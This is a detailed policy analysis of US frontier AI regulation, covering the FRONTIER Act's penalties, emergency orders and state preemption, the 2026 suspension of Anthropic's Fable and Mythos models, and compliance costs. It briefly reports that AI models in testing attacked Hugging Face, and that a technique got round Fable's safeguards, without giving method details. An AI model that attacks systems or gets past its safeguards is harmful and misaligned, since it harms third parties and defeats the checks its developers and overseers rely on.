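Latham & Watkins notes that Illinois's law gives private citizens no right to sue. The biggest difference between the state laws and the federal bill is that the federal bill imposes daily fines. Zweifel-Keegan pointed out in *A view from DC* that the June draft already included them, while the state laws cap a company's liability at between $1 million and $3 million.

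Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Fortune, November 2026). At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A year of fines at $1 million a day would total $365 million, or about 0.5 percent of its annualized revenue of $68 billion. The EU's maximum fine on the same revenue would be about $2 billion. But the EU bases its fines on the previous financial year, so a fast-growing company would pay a smaller share of its current revenue.

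Suppose a developer can make an extra $200 million by releasing a model two weeks before finishing a test that its risk framework requires. California could fine it $1 million for that breach. The FRONTIER Act would allow $14 million if the violation lasted until the company finished the test. Neither fine would stop a company that cared only about profit, even if it were certain to get caught. If regulators caught one such breach in four, the fine would have to be $800 million to cancel the expected gain, and only the EU's maximum is that high.

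The FRONTIER Act also has a weakness in how it divides cases between federal and state officials. If a state attorney general sued a developer and the US Attorney General then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop. It could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding resolution on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore file its own case, settle it for a small penalty and probably end the state's case. Congress could prevent this by requiring a judge to approve any settlement after hearing from the state.

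### Injunctions, reputation and contracts

These laws are too new to provide much evidence of what deters AI developers, but an injunction would probably worry them more than a fine. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could order a developer to comply with its own framework. If the framework barred the release of an untested model, the court could block its release until the developer finished testing it. That would eliminate the $200 million gain in the example above. In Gujarat, too, the plants that cleaned up most were those that risked losing their electricity.

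An injunction works only if someone discovers the breach in time, and an annual audit may come months too late. A court also cannot enforce a promise the developer never made, though this limit does not apply to the older laws California is using against OpenAI.

Damage to a company's reputation could cost it far more than any fine. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 1 percent fall in share price is a loss of $10 billion, about 27 times a full year of fines at $1 million a day. But investors may not care about a missed safety test that hurt nobody, and some may be pleased that the company released its model early. Reputational damage therefore follows visible disasters much more reliably than it follows the carelessness that leads to them.

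Contracts can deter some of that carelessness. A bank or a government agency could require a developer to follow its framework, and reserve the right to cancel and claim a refund if an auditor found a material breach. Cancellation would hurt a developer that depends on a few large customers. However, customers mostly want protection from their own losses, and a bank has little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to help someone start an epidemic. Fines and injunctions are still necessary for harms to people outside the contract.

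### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 of the bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. A licensed verifier that finds such a risk has to refer it to the Secretary. The sponsors added this power after the June draft, which gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release.

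An order can be narrow. For example, it could stop a company from offering virology help to the public while letting vetted laboratories keep using the model. Unless the order says otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by releasing a lightly altered copy.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This is much broader than it sounds, because a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, the definition covers any such risk that exists now, even if the disaster is not close. A Secretary could argue that it covers a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an epidemic next year. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly, but Congress should settle the matter by requiring a substantial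 chance of catastrophe within a stated period, such as six months.

The process starts with a provisional order. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The table shows the deadlines for an order served on March 1.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The provisional order takes effect |
| March 11 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
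| April 10 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| April 15 | The provisional order lapses after 45 days, unless a final order has replaced it |
| July 14 | A final order issued on April 15 lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer that requested a hearing on the first day would get a decision by March 31, and the provisional order would lapse on April 7 if no final order followed. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order to shut down the model. But the Secretary, who issued that order, also runs the hearing or chooses the officer who does.

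A final order requires a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. The Secretary can renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but must make a new finding each time. The Secretary must lift an order once the risk has passed, and has 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift one.

Until there is a final order, courts can hear only constitutional claims. After that, the federal district court in Washington can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. A company could therefore lose a model for 45 days before any judge looked at the evidence. If that model brought in a third of Anthropic's revenue, the company would lose about $2.8 billion in that time at its third-quarter rate. Judges regularly decide urgent cases within days, so Congress could let a developer go to court after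 ten days without putting the public at much risk.

The rule on technical evidence is also badly designed. Before making a finding, the Secretary must do a technical assessment using the methods the Secretary has published for judging the risk, but if there are none, the bill doesn't require an assessment. This gives the Secretary a reason not to publish any, and CAISI has already stopped publishing its research. A deadline for publishing the methods would fix this.

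Defying an order for a full year at $10 million a day would cost a developer $3.65 billion in fines, or about 5 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue. Prison terms would probably deter executives more than fines, which shareholders can pay. A developer cannot defend itself in an enforcement case by arguing that a final order was invalid, so it has to obey the order and challenge it separately.

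An order could not stop the use of a model whose weights are already public. It binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. Unconnected people who had already downloaded the weights would not be bound, and the order could not retrieve their copies.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The administration had no such procedure in June 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to create a secret test of models' hacking abilities and assigned the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.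 The order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing.

Anthropic gave the government a preview of its new model shortly afterward, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department nevertheless ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

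The government appears to have been concerned about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow technique that found a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. It added that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge.

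Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He testified that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and did not need to.

The legal basis was weak but not absurd. Commerce often sends companies private letters requiring licenses for particular exports, such as chips for a Chinese buyer with military links. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this directive's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Commerce had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress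 was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department lacked that power. Lawfare, however, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Three days later, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos, and on June 30 it lifted the export controls on both Mythos and Fable. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes had satisfied officials, so other developers learned little about how to avoid the same controls.

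### Whether the exclusivity clause would have prevented it

The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The clause could stop officials from using the Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers for this purpose. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) identified both as promising tools for overseeing AI.

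The clause might not have stopped the June letter. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce relied on its powers over emerging technologies essential to national security and over items that foreign military intelligence might obtain. The government could argue that the clause did not apply because neither ground is an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic could reply that the real concern was a model that helps people build cyber weapons, which is one of the bill's catastrophic risks. The outcome could depend on how carefully officials worded the letter.

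A better clause would cover any order that restricts a model because of what it can do, whatever reason the government gives. It could exempt ordinary export controls, such as a ban on sending model weights to a particular country. It should also let customers sue, because a developer that needs the government's goodwill may prefer not to.

Section 8 would also have improved on the June process in other ways, by requiring the Secretary to explain the preliminary basis for the order, describe any fix that would end it, and send Congress a copy within three days. But a provisional order could have kept the models offline for longer than the 19 days they were unavailable, and the customer's lawsuit would have had to wait.

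### Licensing in practice

OpenAI seems to have drawn a lesson from what happened to Anthropic. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI cooperated but objected to government control over access becoming normal practice, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

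The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. The Center is a liberal think tank that often criticises the president, but others reached the same view. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, which favours rapid technological progress, describes the executive order as an involuntary approval system in practice. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, "an arbitrary, post-hoc system without any rhyme or reason".

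The description fairly captures the government's leverage. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they skip the voluntary process. A developer that hears this will think hard before refusing a request. Legally, though, a company can still release a model without asking the government, and a court might well have struck down the June letter if it had stayed in force.

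An ordinary licensing system would at least have public criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to obtain it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). As of mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

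Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models and had designated the company a supply chain risk, so some observers suspected retaliation. No public evidence proves this. But an official who wanted to punish one developer or help another could use the same process, and competitors would have no published rule to compare the decision with.

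### Bills that would go further

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before releasing them. Developers would also have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The penalty for releasing a model without complying would be at least $1 million a day, whereas $1 million is the maximum in the FRONTIER Act.

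As introduced, the bill requires developers to take part but does not require their models to pass, so a company could cooperate fully, get a terrible result and still release the model. The bill would give the government far more information before release than the FRONTIER Act would, but no clear power to act on it. The department would have to propose a permanent system to Congress, and that system could include licensing.

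Another bipartisan bill, introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, responds to the attack on Hugging Face. It would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. If "capable" has its ordinary meaning, that standard could cover every leading model. The European Commission has a more conventional power. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though it does not approve models in advance.

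### Approval before release or checks afterward

The best argument for requiring approval before release is that some mistakes are permanent. Nobody can recall published weights or undo an epidemic, and a fine does little good if the damage exceeds everything the company owns. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the June order created the right structure for reviewing models but should have made the review mandatory.

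Opponents worry that officials would misuse a veto. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, including ones that restrict speech. The First Amendment may also limit such a system. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends including First Amendment protections anyway.

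Delay is costly too. The earlier hypothetical model produces $40 billion in benefits a year and could cause a $10 trillion epidemic. A 30-day review would cost about $3.3 billion in lost benefits. If the review halves the chance of an epidemic, it is worth that cost only when the chance was above about 1 in 1,500 to begin with. Reviewing the few most dangerous models could therefore easily pay for itself, but reviewing every model would waste a lot of money on harmless ones.

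The events of 2026 show that requiring approval before release would not be enough. The government had previewed Anthropic's model and still found a reason to pull it after release. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in testing, and at least one was unreleased, so the requirement would not have stopped them. Even with such a requirement, the government needs a power like the one in section 8, which also covers development and internal use.

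A waiting period modeled on American merger law would be a sensible addition. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and the government has to go to court if it wants to block the deal. Congress could apply the same rule to the release of any model substantially more capable than those already on the market. Officials would have time to test the model, but they could not stop its release by doing nothing. The wait would have to be short and the testers well funded, and CAISI currently lacks that funding.

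Open weights need a stricter rule. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the government can stop it when a danger is found after release, but it loses that option once the weights are published. For highly capable models, requiring approval before a developer publishes the weights is therefore justified, provided that the criteria are public and the developer can quickly challenge a refusal in court.

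## Federal preemption of state laws

The FRONTIER Act would give the federal government new powers over AI developers and take some away from the states. Section 9 of the July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, with no end date. In November 2026 Representative Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws remain in force, but the sponsors had not released the new text by the end of that month.

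### What states would lose and keep

The U.S. House of Representatives text takes these subjects away from states and cities:

- what a developer discloses about catastrophic risk, including its policies, test results and models' capabilities;
- audits, assessments and certification of a developer by outsiders, where they concern catastrophic risk;
- a developer's reports to government about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model".

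States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could continue because it relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws. States could also regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for the AI their own agencies buy.

The federal duties apply only to companies with frontier models, but section 9's preemption covers anyone who builds or owns an AI model of any size. For example, the federal bill would not require a developer to disclose catastrophic risks from a powerful model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a state could not require it either.

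The part on incidents is even broader because it is not limited to catastrophes. Read literally, section 9 would block a state law requiring companies that make AI for hospitals to report any case in which a model recommended a dangerous dose. The sponsors probably did not intend this, since the heading refers to "frontier AI". Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned in the group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that drafting problems could extend preemption to laws that protect patients and consumers. Replacing "AI model" with "frontier model" throughout the section would fix most of this problem.

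### The June draft's wider but temporary clause

The Great American AI Act draft would have barred states from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", according to MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026). That would have displaced laws with no connection to catastrophes. Roll Call reported that a document from Trahan listed California's AB 2013 among the laws that would be displaced. AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data. It would probably survive the July bill, because people mostly want that information for reasons unrelated to catastrophes, such as finding out whether a developer used copyrighted work.

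The draft left states free to regulate what happens after deployment. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws do not separate development from deployment. The draft would probably have allowed a rule on how companies offer chatbots to the public, though it might have preempted one that forced a company to retrain its chatbot. The July bill mostly avoids this problem by listing subjects instead.

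The June clause would have expired after three years, but the July clause is permanent. If the federal duties proved too weak in 2030, states could not add to them unless Congress voted to let them. AI changes too quickly for a permanent clause to be a good idea. An end date would also force Congress to review whether the federal system worked before renewing the clause.

### Effect on the three state laws

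The table shows what would happen to SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 if section 9 applies to laws that states have already passed.

| State provision | Laws | Displaced? | Federal replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a risk framework | All three | Yes | Within a year |
| Write and follow the framework | All three | Unclear | Within a year |
| Risk findings in transparency reports | All three | Yes | At once, with a gap described below |
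| Basic facts in transparency reports | All three | Probably not | At once |
| Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | All three | Yes | Once a federal reporting channel opens |
| Incident reports | All three | Yes | Mostly once the channel opens |
| Annual compliance audit | Illinois | Yes | Within a year |
| Filings on ownership | New York, Illinois | Unclear | Within a year |
| Whistleblower protection | California, Illinois | Probably not | None |

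It is unclear whether section 9 preempts a state duty to follow a framework, because the section covers only the framework's disclosure and outside checks on it. Under a literal reading, California could no longer make a company publish its framework but could still fine the company for ignoring it. A court might decide that the duties to publish and to follow a framework are inseparable. It might also find that California's version of the duty to follow conflicts with the federal one, and federal law overrides conflicting state law even without a preemption clause.

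The literal reading also produces an odd result for transparency reports. California could still require a developer to list the languages a model supports, but could not require it to list the catastrophic risks the model poses.

Whistleblower protection should survive because section 9 covers disclosures by developers, not by their employees. The protection would lose some of its value, however, because employees could report breaches of fewer state duties. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 would probably also survive, because they regulate verifiers and auditors but don't require developers to hire them, while New York's proposed annual audits would not survive.

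### What counts as a "new" obligation

The bill does not define "new", and the table depends on what the word means. If a new obligation is one that a state adopts after the Act becomes law, all three state laws would remain in force and section 9 would only stop states from adding to them. If a new obligation is one that goes beyond those in the FRONTIER Act, states could keep duties that match the federal ones but not stricter ones. California could then keep its framework duty, but Illinois, whose audit checks compliance with both the framework and the law, might lose the part that covers the law.

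The change in wording since June favours the state laws. The June draft barred states from continuing existing laws in effect, and the July bill dropped that phrase and added "new". But the July bill also bars states from "enforcing" the laws it covers, and the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as "aimed at" statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Governors had signed all three before the sponsors introduced the bill, so the sponsors evidently meant to displace existing laws. Congress would not be voting on the summary, however, and many judges would give it little weight.

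Illinois's audit requirement is already law but does not begin until January 2028. If the FRONTIER Act became law before then, lawyers could argue over whether the requirement counted as new. Congress could settle this by stating whether section 9 applies to laws enacted before a particular date.

Section 9 also needs a sentence on past violations. Without one, if section 9 displaced SB 53, a company that had violated SB 53 in 2026 could argue that California could no longer enforce it, even for conduct that was illegal at the time.

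### The interval before federal duties begin

Section 9 would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but many of the federal duties would not. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so a date later that year is more realistic for enactment. Suppose a new Congress passed the same text and it became law on July 1, 2027. If section 9 covered existing laws, the following gaps would open:

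| Duty | State duty ends | Federal duty begins | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework (California, New York) | July 1, 2027 | By July 1, 2028 | Up to 12 months |
| Incident reports and internal-use summaries (all three) | July 1, 2027 | By December 28, 2027, if the channel opens on time | About 6 months |
| Retain a compliance auditor (Illinois) | Never begins; due January 1, 2028 | By July 1, 2028 | Up to 6 months |

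The incident gap would last longer if the Under Secretary set up the reporting channel late. Until it opened, developers would have to report only incidents that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, because those reports go to law enforcement.

The federal duty to publish transparency reports would start immediately, but the reports would only have to cover risk assessments a developer makes under its framework. A developer not yet required to have a federal framework could therefore leave the risk section nearly empty.

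Most companies would probably keep their existing frameworks during the interval. But a company that wanted to weaken its promises could do so without publishing a justification, and then enter the federal system with the weaker framework.

### Illinois's alternative

Illinois has a better way to avoid duplication. A developer can follow a federal law instead of the state's if the federal rules on audits and incident reporting are substantially equivalent or stricter. California has a similar provision, but only for incident reports.

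Under this approach, the state duty continues until a federal one can replace it. If Congress later repealed the federal duty, the state's would apply again. A developer would not have to send two reports on the same incident or hire two auditors.

The FRONTIER Act might not qualify, because its audit is narrower than Illinois's, although its incident rules are at least as strict in most respects. Illinois could reasonably decide that the two audits are not equivalent. That would give Congress a reason to improve the federal audit, whereas outright preemption would not.

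The drawback for companies is uncertainty. Each state would judge equivalence for itself, and a state could respond to a new federal law by making its own law stricter.

### The case for one national rule

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said the July bill would prevent a patchwork of state rules. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argued that the risks of AI cross state lines, and they wanted a framework that would survive changes of Congress and administration.

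Supporters of preemption are right that the risks are national, since a model trained in California could help someone start an epidemic in Ohio. But this supports a federal minimum just as well as a ban on stricter state rules. State laws also differ little so far, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's. The differences could grow, and the strongest reason to worry about that is security. If ten states each required a separate audit, ten outside teams might need to see a developer's most sensitive records.

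Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported an estimate by the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. He expects about $561 billion of that to come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers all kinds of state AI laws, so it is very weak evidence about three similar laws that place most of their duties on a handful of companies.

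### Reactions to the June draft

The House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" and objected that it would leave oversight largely to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. That record is a serious reason not to displace state laws before a federal system works.

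Some safety advocates liked the duties but thought the states would give up too much in exchange. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption would be a good first step.

Preemption also divides Republicans. Conservatives such as Representative Chip Roy of Texas oppose it, and conservatives usually object that it takes power from the states and could weaken laws that protect children. The June draft had no child protections of its own, and Obernolte wanted to put them in separate bills (Mitchell, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, 2026). In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill died in the state senate after a letter from the Trump administration. He then defeated a sitting state senator (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

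### Reactions to the July bill

The sponsors answered some of these objections in July by limiting preemption to three subjects and expressly protecting state laws for minors. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, backed the bill, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Rep. Lori Trahan's office published praise from nine organizations, not including CCIA. One supporter quoted by her office still asked Congress not to displace state laws until the federal replacements were ready.

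Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed several of the changes but objected that preemption would start immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. It also criticised the removal of the three-year limit, which made preemption permanent. Both criticisms are correct readings of the text, although the sponsors did narrow the clause.

An August 2026 op-ed in Fortune welcomed the bill and warned against letting the preemption dispute delay federal action. The dispute has made legislation harder to pass, but the bill could lose support from Republicans and companies that want one national rule if it dropped preemption entirely.

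### From the Senate's 99–1 vote to a federal floor

Congress has already rejected broader preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Congress passed the bill without it. Broadband Breakfast, which covered the dispute in detail at the end of November 2026, reported no similar attempt with this year's defense bill.

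In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement saying that federal law could displace a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission alone can preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Pressure may still lead states to weaken their laws. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

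The change described in Trahan's November 19 summary would turn section 9 into "floor preemption", under which states could demand more than the federal law but not less, as with the minimum wage. Illinois could keep its broader audit, but the federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would replace California's 15-day deadline. If the final text let state duties continue until the federal ones began, it would also close the gaps described above.

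Deciding which law is more protective is difficult because each can be stricter in different ways. New York's proposed audit would cover more than the federal one but make less information public. Comparing whole laws would invite prolonged litigation. Congress should instead have courts compare individual duties, and should require developers to meet the stricter version of each duty unless they cannot comply with both versions.

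Democrats will control the House from January, which makes it more likely to pass a federal floor, meaning a set of minimum requirements. But a floor would give companies much less of what they wanted from a federal law, because states could still add duties. Trump could also veto it, since it would conflict with what he has asked for. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) quotes his demand for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes.

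## Expected effects on safety, cost and competition

Supporters of mandatory risk frameworks and third-party verification, whether state or federal, expect outside checks to catch false claims, protect careful companies from less careful rivals, and give the public a reason to trust AI. Some critics think the rules would burden developers and protect the largest ones. Others think the rules would reassure the public but change little else. The direct cost looks small for the companies covered. The effect on safety is much harder to predict, because most of these laws and bills cannot make a developer abandon a dangerous plan.

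### Supporters and their interests

*What They're Saying*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he saw flaws in it. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought outside evaluation would quickly give the government insight into AI companies and their internal use of models, making it less reliant on improvised executive action. The trade group TechNet welcomed the bill as part of the debate but did not endorse it.

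CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on September 15 that OpenAI supported parts of the bill. It was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. Anthropic supported Illinois's audit law and published its own proposal for federal rules in June. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Anthropic wrote that "self-assessment is not enough" and called for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against developers seeking out lenient evaluators. It also wanted the government to be able to block or deter deployment of models that outside assessors found too risky. OpenAI's June blueprint would have given the government only an advisory role.

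Both companies would have to comply, which makes their support more credible than praise from people who would bear no cost. But they can easily afford it, and each would gain if the law also restrained its rivals. Fathom wants Congress to adopt the system it devised, which would make verification mandatory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary injuries and property damage.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked in the Trump White House in 2025, favours light regulation but reached a similar idea. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed that government authorise private bodies to certify developers that chose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball later joined the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the FRONTIER Act, but his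 own proposal was voluntary.

### Catching false claims

Outside checks could improve safety by making developers more careful. A verifier compares a developer's public claims with private evidence and reports any difference. Customers, investors or prosecutors then react. Developers that expect this take more care over what they claim and do.

There is good evidence that outside reviewers can find problems and report them honestly. METR found that Anthropic had publicly understated how much AI was speeding up its research, and pollution auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly once the plants they audited no longer chose and paid them. It is less certain that such reports would lead to action, because an American official who received an unfavorable report on an AI developer would often have little power to act on it.

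Developers can also avoid exposure by claiming less, so the benefit depends on rules that require specific claims, such as each test's result and the threshold it was meant to inform.

### Whether a common floor makes caution cheaper

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training on the grounds that its competitors would keep training. In principle, a law that bound every large developer would address this concern.

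For example, two rival developers are each considering a safeguard that costs $20 million. A disaster at either company would hurt both, so each safeguard saves each company $60 million in expected losses. But a company that adopts the safeguard alone releases its model later and loses $200 million of business to its rival. The table shows the result for one of the companies.

| | Rival adopts the safeguard | Rival skips it |
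|---|---|---|
| Company adopts it | Gains $100 million | Loses $160 million |
| Company skips it | Gains $260 million | Breaks even |

Each company is $160 million better off without the safeguard, whatever its rival does, so both skip it. Yet each would be $100 million better off if both adopted it than if neither did. A law requiring both to adopt it would therefore increase their profits and make them safer.

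To change this outcome, a law would have to specify the safeguard and impose an expected penalty of more than $160 million, or let a court order the company to comply. The state laws do not specify the safeguard or impose an expected penalty that large. They mostly hold each developer to its own promises, and their largest fine is $3 million per violation. They could even make caution more expensive for a company that had promised more than its rivals.

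The FRONTIER Act could set an effective minimum standard for risk frameworks if the Under Secretary wrote demanding requirements. With weak requirements, the companies would stay roughly where they are in the table.

### Public trust

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, argued that a technical lead will matter little if people do not trust AI enough to adopt it. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in adoption, but distrust is widespread. Gallup found that six in ten Americans distrusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, and that people with less trust also used it less. Among AI users, 46 percent trusted it at least somewhat.

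This correlation doesn't show that more trust would lead to more use, because people may come to trust AI by using it. It also doesn't show that a verifier's report would persuade anyone. A voluntary pilot that Connecticut authorised in May may produce some evidence. Independent experts check whether products meet the state's safety outcomes, and companies can advertise the result.

More trust is only a benefit if the models deserve it. A law that raised trust in a dangerous model would make things worse.

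### What compliance would cost

Published cost estimates mostly concern other kinds of AI rules. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together these costs are 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. That percentage can't be applied to frontier models, because the estimate was for products such as hiring tools and the cost of a risk framework does not rise in proportion to the cost of training a model.

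METR's assessment of Anthropic, which took two and a half people about eleven weeks, is a better starting point for estimating costs. At $400,000 per person per year, the labour cost roughly $210,000. A verifier that studied 20 questions of similar difficulty twice a year would need about $8.5 million a year for labour.

The table uses this figure to estimate the yearly cost of the FRONTIER Act for a company that only just qualifies for each of the bill's upper tiers. It assumes the company's compliance staff cost $500,000 each. The auditors' fees are guesses.

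| Yearly cost | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance auditor | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| Licensed verifier | None | $8.5 million |
| Compliance staff | $5 million (10 people) | $25 million (50 people) |
| Total | $6.5 million | $36.5 million |
| Share of AI development spending | 2 percent | 1.1 percent |
| Share of revenue | 39 percent | 2.2 percent |

The estimate leaves out computing time for tests and the hours engineers spend answering questions. Even if those doubled the total, it would be around 2 percent of development spending for a very large developer, and about 0.2 percent of Anthropic's annual spending on compute and infrastructure at the third-quarter rate.

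The $6.5 million cost is a large share of the smaller company's revenue because the bill's revenue threshold is so low. Under the states' higher threshold, it would be at most 1.3 percent of revenue. A company that meets the spending test also has investors who can afford to add another 2 percent to its spending.

### Delay, secrets and new competitors

Delaying a release could cost a developer far more than compliance. If one model brings in a third of Anthropic's revenue, releasing it a week late would cost the company about $430 million at its third-quarter revenue rate, nearly twelve times the yearly compliance cost in the table. Users would also wait longer for the model's benefits.

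Neither the FRONTIER Act nor any state law requires a developer to wait for an auditor before releasing a model. A company would mostly wait because its own framework required a test, or because it feared what a verifier would find. Sometimes the delay would be worthwhile, but it would be a drawback if companies held back harmless models to avoid arguments with verifiers, and officials should look for signs of this.

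Sharing trade secrets with assessors is a more serious concern for developers, since a stolen training method could help a rival catch up. If 200 employees can see a company's most sensitive research, letting in 20 assessors raises the number of people who could leak it by a tenth. Reading rooms on the developer's premises reduce this risk but do not remove it, because assessors remember what they read and may later work for a competitor.

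Critics also worry that regulation protects incumbents by making it harder for new companies to compete. Supporters answer that the thresholds exempt startups. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, praised the FRONTIER Act for focusing on a handful of companies and leaving everyone else alone. Lehane also wanted rules that did not apply to startups or researchers far from the frontier.

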